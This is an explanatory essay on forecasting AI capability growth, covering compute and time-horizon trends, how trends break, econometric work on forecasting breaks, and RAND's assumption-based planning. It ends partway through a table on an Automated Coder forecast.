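# Forecasting AI capability regimes and the dependencies that hold them in place

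## Capability regimes and what they depend on

AI capability forecasting estimates what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Most forecasts begin with a quantity that has grown at a steady rate for several years, such as the computing power used to train the largest models, and extend that trend into the future. The trend depends on chip factories delivering more each year, developers finding data to train on, customers and investors paying for the work, and governments permitting the training. If one of these stops, the trend may stop too.

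A regime is a period in which one stable relation, such as a constant growth rate or a market structure, describes the data. A dependency is a condition in the world that must hold for the regime to continue. A break is the point where the relation stops describing the data, whether the trend then speeds up or slows down.

### A straight line on a logarithmic chart

The growth of training compute is probably the clearest regime in AI. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their day) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten, and its slope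 is the growth rate.

Forecasters often give the same rate as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the doubling time of training compute at 5.2 months, which is about 2.3 doublings a year (12/5.2), or about fivefold yearly growth (2^2.3). A change of a few months in doubling time makes a large difference to yearly growth, which is 3.3-fold at seven months and eightfold at four.

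When quantities multiply each other, their slopes on a logarithmic chart add up, so a forecaster can split the growth of training compute into parts. Training compute rises by about 0.70 orders of magnitude a year (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten). *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5 times a year, which supplies 0.40 of that. Epoch AI finds that developers have made training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, which supplies another 0.15. The remaining 0.15 may come from better use of each chip or from the biggest developers holding a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI reports that this share has been growing, because revenue and funding have let Anthropic and OpenAI expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole. The split is rough, because the chip figure starts in 2024 and the others in 2020. Still, it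 shows a dependency that the straight line hides, since part of the slope comes from a share that cannot grow past 100%.

### From computing power to capability

One way to forecast performance from training compute is to use a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. A common form is *L* = *L*₀ + *aC*^(−*b*), where *L* is the error, *C* is training compute, *L*₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to past models. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the removable part of the error by the same proportion, which would be about 11% if *b* were 0.05. So while compute grows at a constant rate, the removable error falls at a constant rate, as long as developers also have enough suitable data and keep to a similar kind of training. But *L* is usually the error in predicting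 text, and the formula has no term for which jobs a system can do.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR first pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks from a suite of over a hundred. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

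For GPT-5 that length was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The number measures task difficulty, not the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter than the human time. The agent's success rate also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

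Time horizons also form a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart. METR's first paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the dependency on compute with an equation in which future horizon growth changes in proportion to future compute growth.

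METR fitted an exponential trend because straight-line and hyperbolic curves fitted the data up to March 2025 much worse. It did not use an S-shaped curve, which would level off at some ceiling, because the early half of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data yield very different ceilings. Measurements from inside a regime therefore contain very little information about where the regime ends. That information has to come mostly from the conditions the regime depends on.

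### Extrapolation and reasoning from difficulty

Forecasters disagree about how much to rely on extrapolating trends. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) distinguishes two methods. One is to extrapolate from past capabilities and their rate of change. The other is to estimate how hard a task is from first principles, based on how much computation the human brain uses, how much training data exists, and how many resources it takes to give a system feedback on the task.

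Anyone who extrapolates assumes that the causes of past progress will persist, and usually also that future systems will do more of what present ones do. Erdil's main example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and automation would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of the total. Costs on these tasks fall by 15%, which raises productivity on them by about 17.6%, so the overall gain is 4.6% of 17.6%, or about 0.8%. Erdil finds this reasonable if AI amounts to better versions of today's language models, but he objects to keeping the list of tasks fixed. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do that had no entry for programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering.

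For tasks that no current system can do, there is no trend to extend, and Erdil reasons from the brain instead. He lists four conditions that together should suffice to match it on any cognitive task:

- about 10^15 operations per second while the system runs
- about 10^24 operations of training, roughly a human life up to the age of 30
- as much training data as a person takes in over the same years
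- a training algorithm as good as the one evolution found, which must fit in well under 100 megabytes (the size of the genome) and take far less than 10^45 operations to discover

According to Erdil, developers already meet every condition except the algorithm for most tasks. He spreads the probability of finding it evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between the computation spent so far (10^26 to 10^30 operations) and 10^45 operations. If the cumulative total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover three more orders of magnitude. The chance of finding the algorithm by then is 20% if the search starts from 10^30 (three of fifteen orders of magnitude), or 16% if it starts from 10^26 (three of nineteen). Erdil halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10% because developers, unlike evolution, can make up for a worse algorithm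 with more training.

The assumptions here are at least as strong as Acemoglu's. The even spread is a way to express ignorance, and a different spread would give a different answer. The second method also depends on the compute trend, because the thousandfold growth is an extrapolation of about fourfold a year for five years. Erdil's comparison of track records is a bit uneven too, because he compares failed extrapolations with Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, which nobody can score yet. He still seems right to use extrapolation for the rate of progress on tasks that systems already do passably, and first principles for the tasks they cannot do at all. Reasoning from difficulty also doesn't have to lead to early dates. A month later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work.

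### Breaks upward, breaks downward, and replacements

Growth in training compute could slow if training runs stop getting longer, though it might not. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, the trend would break, with its slope falling from 0.70 to about 0.55 orders of magnitude a year. Growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to about six and a half.

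Developers could respond, however, by training on more chips. If they did so fast enough, the line would stay straight, but chip supply would replace the earlier dependency. This change is easy to miss because the forecast still comes true. The approach also has limits. Epoch AI points out that once a few developers hold most of the world's AI chips, their growth is tied to total production. The industry's capital spending is also already close to $1 trillion a year. Efficiency gains may reduce the need for more chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

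Breaks can also go upward. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a central estimate that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

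The change of slope is better supported than the explanation for it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to the company catching up with the frontier. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Whether the slope changed at all also depends on which data series is used. On the day METR's report came out, *Trends in AI* still gave a single rate for the industry's frontier, 14 index points a year since the arrival of reasoning models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

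The growth rate of a total can rise even when the growth rates of its parts do not. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plots the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, on a logarithmic chart. The line looks fairly straight, but that is weak evidence of a constant growth rate, since revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and eightfold, at an annualised rate, in 2026 to date. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic made up a growing share of the total.

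### How a dependency stays hidden

Some dependencies go unstated, often because they look like facts about the technology. Between 2012 and 2019, most successful AI systems learned from labelled examples to make predictions, and economists came to describe AI as a machine for cheap prediction. That description depended on this training method remaining dominant, and it failed when generative models arrived. The passages that Erdil quotes present prediction as what AI is, so a reader would have had no reason to watch for a change of method.

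Other dependencies have been described in print, but nobody tracks them. METR has long cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. A forecast that uses time horizons to predict the automation of research therefore depends on progress carrying over to work that can't be scored automatically. Little data on this had come from inside an AI company until OpenAI published success rates by task length in September 2026. Naam calculates from OpenAI's and Google's figures that their systems reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes, which is 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates imply. The way METR times tasks explains part of the gap, but the rest is harder to account for. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam says an expert in the particular field might be up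 to ten times faster.

METR has since begun to test the carry-over. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November 2026 update, included tasks that call for judgment. In one of them, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

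In a looser sense, a dependency is also hidden when everyone watches it but misjudges the timing. Forecasts of steady progress depend on AI not speeding up AI research very much, and few conditions have had more attention. Anthropic had named a threshold of two years of progress in one year. According to Rodriguez, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached it. METR estimated that the speed-up in October was about twofold. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR would not have been surprised by a true value as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so the size of the misjudgment is uncertain.

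Each of these failures calls for different work, done in order. A forecaster has to find the assumptions, estimate how much the forecast depends on each, monitor the ones it depends on most, since nobody can monitor everything, and then put probabilities on their failure. For training runs, the first step is to notice that the compute trend includes their growing length. Longer runs account for roughly 0.15 of the 0.70 orders of magnitude of growth a year, though Epoch AI's own estimate, for the period since 2018, is higher, at about a third of all scaling. The forecaster then tracks the length of new runs and the number of chips they use. The probabilities have to cover two events, that runs stop lengthening by a given date and that developers fail to make up the difference, because compute would fall below the trend only if both happened.

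## When a break can be forecast at all

Monitoring a dependency is useful only if its failure gives some sign beforehand. Economists have studied when this happens, because sudden shifts in the economy have ruined many of their forecasts. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, set out six conditions that must all hold for anyone to forecast a break successfully:

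1. The break is predictable, which usually means that its causes exist before it happens.
2. Information relevant to predicting it exists.
3. The forecaster has that information when making the forecast.
4. The forecasting model embodies the information.
5. There is a workable way to select the right model.
6. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, and come with an accurate measure of their uncertainty.

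They add two fallbacks for breaks that nobody foresees. The forecaster can forecast how the break will unfold once it has begun, and can have a robust method ready to avoid repeating the same error afterward.

If each of the six conditions had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all six holding would be only about 26%.

### The 2004 tsunami

Castle and colleagues illustrate the conditions with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, because people argue less about causes in physics than in economics. A release of tension where one of the earth's plates slides beneath another caused an undersea earthquake off the west coast of Sumatra, which set off the tsunami. Because these causes came first, the tsunami was predictable in principle. An earthquake lowers the stress in one part of a fault and raises it in others, which helps geologists work out where the next one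 is likely, but their estimates of when are still very wide.

Relevant information was harder to get. At the time, nobody had what they needed to predict the earthquake, although researchers showed in 2006 that the stress in that zone had been measurable. Sensors like those in the Pacific could have detected the wave before it reached land, but the Indian Ocean had none.

With sensors in place, the other conditions would have been fairly easy to meet. Forecasters in the Pacific already had models that used a wave's origin, speed and force to predict when and where it would arrive. They could use physical theory to choose the right model, which would not have been possible a few centuries earlier. Their forecasts were accurate to within small margins, though the shape of the seabed and the shore caused some variation.

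Someone who can't predict an event can still watch for it and then predict its delayed effects. For example, forecasters can warn people about a tsunami after detecting the earthquake, without having predicted the earthquake itself. AI has similar delays. If nobody orders a new chip factory this year, there can be a chip shortage several years later.

Whether a break is predictable also depends on what information the forecaster has. Castle and colleagues imagine a Māori observer on the New Zealand shore in October 1769, just before Captain Cook's ship arrived. The observer could not have predicted the arrival, and had no words for much of what was on board, such as cannons. Someone on the Moon with a good telescope could have predicted it by following the ship's course, though the ship might still have hit a hidden rock. A variable *ν* is unpredictable relative to a set of information *I*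 if D(*ν* | *I*) = D(*ν*), where D is the probability distribution, which means that knowing *I* doesn't change the odds of any outcome. A claim that nobody can forecast some event is therefore incomplete until it specifies the information that forecasters have or could get.

### Regular forces and break drivers

Predicting a break often requires different information from what a forecasting model normally uses. A model of how much money people want to hold in cash and bank accounts normally contains incomes, prices and interest rates, which Castle and colleagues call regular forces. They use "break drivers" for causes outside the model's usual variables, such as laws, wars or inventions. For AI, the regular forces might be computing power, data and spending, while an export ban or a new training method would be a break driver. The boundary depends on what the model already includes, so it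 isn't sharp.

In simplified form, they write the expected outcome as *h*₀(*J*) + *h*₁(*K*), where *J* stands for the regular forces and *K* for the break drivers. The second term is usually zero and jumps to a new value when a break driver acts. Anyone who fits a model to years without breaks therefore estimates only *h*₀, and may get an excellent fit without learning anything about *h*₁.

Their example comes from *Modeling the Demand for Narrow Money* (Hendry and Ericsson, 1990), which covers Britain and the United States. A British law, which Castle and colleagues call the Banking Act of 1984, legalised interest on sight deposits (bank balances that can be withdrawn at any time). Until then, keeping money in such an account had meant giving up the interest it could earn elsewhere. Once banks paid interest on these deposits, that cost fell, and people wanted to hold more money at the same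 incomes and prices. The law was the break driver, and the interest rate on deposits was the regular force that it shifted.

The break in the demand for money thus followed a break in one of its inputs. Castle and colleagues take the general rule from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright: if a constant relation links an outcome to an input, the outcome's average can jump only if the input's average has jumped. A forecaster must therefore either see the input jump early enough or predict that jump. This is sometimes easier than forecasting the outcome directly. A law, for example, is usually public for months before it takes effect, and people then need time to respond.

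A model that already contains the right input may not break. In *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, Taylor included the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts in an equation for a wider measure of British money. The equation forecast well for twenty quarters, from 1981 to 1985. But Taylor was writing after those years and knew which innovation to include, while a forecaster in 1980 would have had to guess.

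If a similar break has already happened elsewhere, data from it can sometimes replace the guess. People take time to learn about a new kind of account, and Hendry and Ericsson modelled this for Britain with a learning curve that researchers had estimated from American data.

One important exception to the rule about breaks is that an ordinary change can cause a break by crossing a threshold. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 95. If its assets lose slightly more than 5% of their value, it goes bankrupt and closes, even if its assets have often moved by almost that much before. Castle and colleagues suggest Lehman Brothers as a possible case. In such cases, a forecaster needs to know the distance to the threshold.

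Estimating a threshold from past data requires at least one earlier crossing, and even then the forecast can improve only slightly. Castle and colleagues simulated series with a built-in threshold and gave the forecasting model the correct form. At the moment of a break, the model clearly beat simple benchmarks when breaks were moderate, but the benchmarks did better when breaks were large or frequent. Thresholds that follow from arithmetic or accounting are easier to use, such as the 100% ceiling on the biggest AI developers' share of the world's chips.

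### Why a shifted average does so much damage

Clements and Hendry (2010) argue in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* that having the wrong model, which many forecasters worry about most, is often a smaller problem than it seems. They list seven sources of forecast error and ask which of them produce errors that average out to zero. If a model omits a variable that fluctuates around a constant level, its forecasts get noisier, but they are too high about as often as they are too low. Random shocks have the same effect, and uncertainty about the model's parameters mostly does too.

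A location shift is a break in which the long-run average of a series moves to a new value. After one, an unchanged model misses in the same direction every time. Castle and colleagues simulate a series that closes a fifth of the gap to its long-run average in each period:

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = −0.2(*y*ₜ₋₁ − *μ*) + random error

Here *μ* is the long-run average. In period 95 it jumps from 0 to 20, and over the next four periods *y* averages 4, 7.2, 9.8 and 11.8. A model that still uses the old average forecasts 0, 3.2, 5.8 and 7.8, which is 4 too low each time. The error stays at a fifth of the shift until someone changes the model, because the model keeps pulling its forecasts back towards the old average.

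The jump in this simulation came from a second variable that had been there from the start, with an average of about 4, but began to affect *y* only in period 95. Including it in the model all along didn't help much. After 94 periods with no effect, its estimated weight stayed close to zero even as new data came in, although the true weight was now one. This is a serious problem for anyone who looks for dependencies statistically. If governments have always allowed large training runs, the data can't be used to estimate what a ban would do, and the forecaster has to get that estimate from elsewhere.

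When a growth trend breaks, its average growth rate shifts, and a forecast that keeps the old rate overestimates or underestimates the level by more each year. If training runs stopped getting longer and this cut compute growth from 0.70 to 0.55 orders of magnitude a year, a forecast that extended the old trend would be too high by a factor of 1.4 after one year, 2 after two years and 2.8 after three.

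How long a break harms forecasts depends partly on how the method uses past data. *SynForecast* (2026) compares pairs of artificial monthly series that differ only by one sudden jump. A neural network that used only the latest 18 months was almost unaffected by earlier jumps, but jumps within that window made its forecasts much worse. A method fitted to the whole history was much less affected by a jump six months old. All the jumps came before the forecast, so the test measures how well methods recover from a break, not whether they can predict one.

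The two fallbacks also help only after a break. In Castle and colleagues' simulation, every method without advance information about the jump missed it by 4. Adding the latest error to the next forecast then brought the average error close to zero, but added noise. In another simulation, the forecaster modelled the break while it was happening, knowing its date and shape and estimating only its size and speed. For the first few periods, these forecasts were only about as accurate as those of simple robust rules that used none of this knowledge. Clements and Hendry concede that one such rule doesn't really forecast, since it tracks outcomes closely only after they happen.

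### The record so far, and warnings that prevent the event

Castle and colleagues admit that they have no clear economic example of a break that someone forecast. Among the possible sources of information they consider, leading indicators have a poor record, surveys usually arrive too late, and people who bet in prediction markets seem to assume that no shift is coming. Some causes of the 2007 to 2009 financial crisis were visible in advance, but others, such as huge loans kept off banks' balance sheets, came to light only later.

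They thought the attempt worthwhile anyway, partly because of progress in forecasting volcanic eruptions. Over about fifty years, volcanologists moved from recognising patterns to modelling the underlying processes, and they now give their forecasts as probabilities. Economics has not obviously made similar progress. Climate Econometrics' *Forecasting Challenges* (2022) introduces a later paper by Castle, Doornik and Hendry on economic shifts, climate change and pandemics, and its emphasis is on robust methods. Castle and Hendry's *Seeing into the Future* likewise develops methods that avoid systematic failure after a location shift. Researchers who have spent years on the problem seem to have had more success recovering from breaks than predicting them.

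The lack of examples may make breaks seem harder to forecast than they are, because a trusted warning can prevent the event it predicts. If a reliable forecaster predicted a crisis, governments and banks would try to prevent it, and the forecast would look wrong if they succeeded. Castle and colleagues compare this to a brake repair that later lets a driver stop in time to avoid an accident. The driver wouldn't fault the garage because the accident never happened.

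This can only explain missing examples where people can affect the outcome. A tsunami warning saves lives but doesn't stop the wave, so anyone can check the warning afterwards. A warning about an AI chip shortage is different because manufacturers may respond by building more factories. Forecasters can also use the same argument to excuse any false alarm. One remedy is a conditional warning, such as predicting a shortage by a given year unless factories increase their orders by a given amount. Others can then check whether orders increased, and score the forecast only if they didn't.

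### New technical paradigms

A stronger claim is that some breaks in AI cannot be forecast at all. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider four routes by which AI might progress from human-level general intelligence to superintelligence, meaning systems more capable than large organisations of people. The routes are more computing power and data, new technical paradigms, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI that improves AI. They argue that only the first lets a forecaster fit a model to past data, and they call predicting true paradigm shifts and their effects "near impossible".

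The content of a new paradigm seems impossible to forecast in detail. A forecaster would need to know how the new method works and how its performance grows with resources, and anyone who knew that would have done much of the work of inventing it. Genewein and colleagues mention candidates, including chips modelled on neurons and new ways of pretraining, but they describe their account of what these might bring as speculation.

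The claim is also partly true by definition. Genewein and colleagues call a change an evolution of the current paradigm if a large research community is already working on it with the biggest models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures, which are harder to anticipate. A change visible enough to attract many researchers is therefore likely to count as an evolution. But evolutions can break a trend too. Genewein and colleagues discuss systems that use more computation to reason before answering under the heading of evolution, yet Epoch AI dates the current slope of its capability index from the arrival of those systems. So the claim may not cover many of the breaks that matter to a forecaster.

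Forecasting that a regime will end requires much less information than forecasting what will replace it. The end may come from a limit that people can already describe, such as the one Epoch AI expects on the length of training runs. The cause of that limit already exists, the reasoning is public, and forecasters can model it by treating run length separately from total compute. But Epoch AI's interval for the date spans four years, so the forecast is useful for a ten-year plan and much less useful for next year's budget.

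Genewein and colleagues think progress under the current paradigm may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade, and they expect new paradigms to arise in response. If limits do prompt new paradigms, evidence that the current approach is nearing its limits should raise the probability of a paradigm shift, even when nobody can say what the new paradigm will be. But a ceiling may not lead to a shift, because developers may get around it, for instance by training on data that their models generate. A better method could also arrive while the old one is still improving.

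A forecaster can also put a probability on an invention without describing it, as Erdil did for a training algorithm that matches evolution's. Such an estimate is rough, but probably better than leaving the possibility out.

A forecaster who knows that a regime will end still doesn't know how growth will change. Growth may slow if an input runs out, while a new method could speed it up or cause a single jump before it returns to the old rate. A forecast therefore needs a probability that the regime ends by a given date and a much wider range of growth rates for the period after it ends. Genewein and colleagues suggest that research on the limits of any intelligent system, whatever its design, could reduce the uncertainty. Such limits would apply even to a paradigm nobody has thought of yet, but they are probably too loose to help much with forecasts for the next few years.

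## Finding the assumptions behind a forecast

Most forecasts leave some of their conditions unwritten, and a forecaster can't watch a condition, or put a probability on its failure, until someone has written it down. RAND, an American policy research institute, developed a procedure for finding unwritten assumptions in military plans, and it transfers fairly easily to forecasts. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the procedure into five steps. The first is to identify the important assumptions, and the second is to identify events that could overturn them. The other three prepare an organisation to respond, for instance by choosing signposts (warning signs named in advance).

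RAND did this work for the US Army, whose planners looked up to 30 years ahead by extending trends. Dewar and colleagues thought planning for one likely future had been reasonable during the Cold War. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, no single future was very likely, and they advised planners to start from the assumptions they were already making.

### Where to look

Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans or current operations. They deliberately did not make the definition depend on whether the assertion is true. They treat the statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks as an assumption, even though it sounds like a fact, because it rests on indirect measurement. AI forecasts contain many figures of this kind, such as the current doubling time of a capability score.

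Assumptions can be explicit, because a superior imposed them or the planners chose them openly, or implicit, because nobody noticed them or wanted to write them down. The 1990 Army draft that RAND examined, on how the Army would fight in the future, took for granted that there would still be a separate Army 15 years later.

The best place to look for assumptions is in choices that could sensibly have gone another way. When military planners write "We will stress offensive operations", they reveal what they expect of the world, because they could have stressed defence. Readers learn little from a promise to produce the highest quality soldiers, since no army would aim for the lowest. In a forecast, the choices include which data series to extend, from which year, and with what kind of curve.

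To show that a plan contains an implicit assumption, Dewar and colleagues note where the plan relies on the assumed condition, how the plan would suffer without it, and whether the planners discuss what they would do then. They also interview the planners and read speeches, testimony and earlier studies. Lessonist's *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar* (2026) recommends searching the document for "will" and "must" as a quicker start. "Will" tends to mark beliefs about the world, and "must" beliefs about what the organisation has to do.

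In the 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains how assumptions become hidden. An organisation may state an assumption openly, then forget it after years of success. A plan can also add new assumptions while solving the original problem. Dewar imagines a company that responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factories in a novel way. The company now depends on equipment arriving on time and on interest rates staying stable for three years. Similarly, AI developers who respond to a shortage of human-written text by training on model-generated data come to depend on the quality of that data.

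Outsiders often notice assumptions the planners missed. Dewar suggests giving them the list with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites them to add something obvious.

RAND's team found 23 assumptions in the Army document, 15 explicit and eight implicit. They published a sample of nine and judged that only the implicit assumptions in that sample were arguably important.

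### Testing an assumption by negation

An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan. Dewar and colleagues test this by supposing that the assumption is false and asking what the organisation would do differently. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, and had spent a great deal preparing to do so. But its operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone, so this assumption was not load-bearing. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective. This assumption was load-bearing, because the whole concept would be in serious trouble if the weapons were ineffective.

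The test needs a threshold for what counts as a significant change. Dewar and colleagues don't set a number of assumptions to keep, though they say 2,000 is clearly too many, and they suggest raising the threshold if the list gets too long. They would rather keep too many than too few, because they expect the worst disruptions to come from judgments that people now treat as facts.

The test reveals little about a plan that avoids hard choices. RAND tried it on an Army list that ranked every useful equipment modernisation without regard to cost. The list covered almost anything that might happen, so the assumptions behind it were too general to be useful. After the Army cut the list to fit a budget, it reflected a much narrower view of the future and was suitable for the method. A forecast that AI progress may speed up, slow down or stay the same has the same problem as the original list.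 It has no load-bearing conditions, because no outcome would contradict it.

### Pairing assumptions with events

In the second step, the forecaster first chooses a time span. Without one, every assumption is vulnerable, since almost anything can fail eventually. The forecaster then collects what Dewar and colleagues call elements of change, which are events or conditions that differ from today, could plausibly occur within the time span, and bear on the plan. Dewar and colleagues warn against judging relevance too narrowly. For example, Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch but dismissed it as a curiosity with little to do with their profession.

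An assumption can usually fail in several ways, and each should have its own entry. The US Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Army to leave, American voters demanded a withdrawal, the United States disbanded the Army, or the threat disappeared. The last of these happened, but planners would not have picked it as the most plausible of the five, so anyone who had recorded only the most likely cause would have been watching for the wrong event.

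RAND collected such events through a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own. The organisers asked the experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war, and to work out the Army's new role by asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The format made it hard to extrapolate from the news, and each question revealed a change that the expert considered possible and important. Sixteen people began the exercise and 14 finished it.

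RAND's team then matched the questions to the assumptions and carried four pairs forward. For example, they paired the assumption about long-range weapons with the question of whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport. Dewar and colleagues had no systematic procedure for the matching, which they describe as a creative process. They found that the first step requires people who know the organisation well, while outsiders may be better at the second. But every participant in their exercise worked at RAND, including the Army officers on assignment there.

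If the list of pairs is still too long, planners can rank them by risk, which is roughly the importance of the assumption multiplied by the probability that it fails. Dewar and colleagues advise against cutting the list early, because planners who did so would have dropped the disappearance of the Soviet threat as too unlikely.

### Three other aids, and the evidence for them

Intelligence analysts use a similar method called the key assumptions check. *A Tradecraft Primer*, which the US government published in 2009, tells analysts to write down their conclusion, list every premise it needs, and ask why each premise must be true and what information would undermine it. These steps are close to the first two in RAND's method, but they start from a conclusion instead of a plan. There is little evidence on whether the check makes analysis more accurate. Artner, Girven and Bruce found in a 2016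 RAND report that American intelligence agencies had rarely evaluated structured techniques of this kind.

In a premortem, a team imagines that the forecast date has passed and the forecast was wrong, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, and attributed this to *Back to the Future*, a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington.

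That study supports a narrower claim. Mitchell and colleagues asked people to explain events, and varied separately whether an event was past or future and whether it was certain or merely possible. People gave longer explanations for certain events, and more of their reasons were specific incidents. Moving the event into the past did little by itself. So a team should probably treat the forecast's failure as a settled fact and ask why it failed, instead of asking why it might fail. The experiments could not show whether the explanations were correct.

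*Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, which asked people to imagine succeeding or failing in the past, present or future, describes earlier findings on the subject as apparently contradictory. It proposes that, over time, people change their view of how stable the causes are. If so, a premortem could change what kinds of causes people name as well as how many.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 on people judging a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. This is useful if people start out overconfident, but the experiment didn't test whether they found the plan's real weaknesses.

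Structured debate has somewhat better evidence. In one version, a group writes down its recommendation and assumptions, and a second group negates those assumptions and builds a rival recommendation from the result. The two groups then argue until they agree on a set of assumptions. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan tested this method on 120 business students, comparing it with devil's advocacy, where the second group only criticises, and with ordinary consensus. Debate and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and debate produced the best assumptions. But these were ratings of quality in a classroom exercise, and the assumptions were not tested against real events.

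The students in the consensus groups were more satisfied with their groups and more willing to accept the decisions. RAND's evidence for its own method also rests on users' opinions. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Following a single plan for years can't prove it either, unless a competing plan runs alongside. They propose instead to ask whether planners find the method useful. They call the method a success by that measure, but people may prefer a method that gives worse results.

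With so little evidence, the choice between the methods depends mostly on what each one produces. The key assumptions check produces a list of assumptions, the premortem yields events that might overturn those assumptions, and debate can expose assumptions that everyone on a team shares. All three take little effort compared with the harm a badly wrong forecast can do.

### What one AI forecast needs

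The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, regularly predicts when a company will build an Automated Coder. The group defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Kokotajlo (2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) gave a median date of mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland gave mid-2030.

In August, the group added a simpler model with only three inputs. The first is coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. The other two are the doubling time of uplift minus one, and the uplift at which an AI would count as an Automated Coder. If *U* is today's uplift, *U*\* the uplift required and *d* the doubling time, then

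months until an Automated Coder = *d* × log₂[(*U*\* − 1)/(*U* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The doubling applies to the uplift minus 1, which must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives a date of about May 2028.

The formula makes the negation test easy to run. The delays in the table are in months and are calculated from Kokotajlo's medians by changing one input at a time. The events are examples.

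| What the forecast needs | If it is false | An event that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift keeps growing at the present rate | A doubling time of ten months adds 21 months | Models become more skilled but not more trustworthy |
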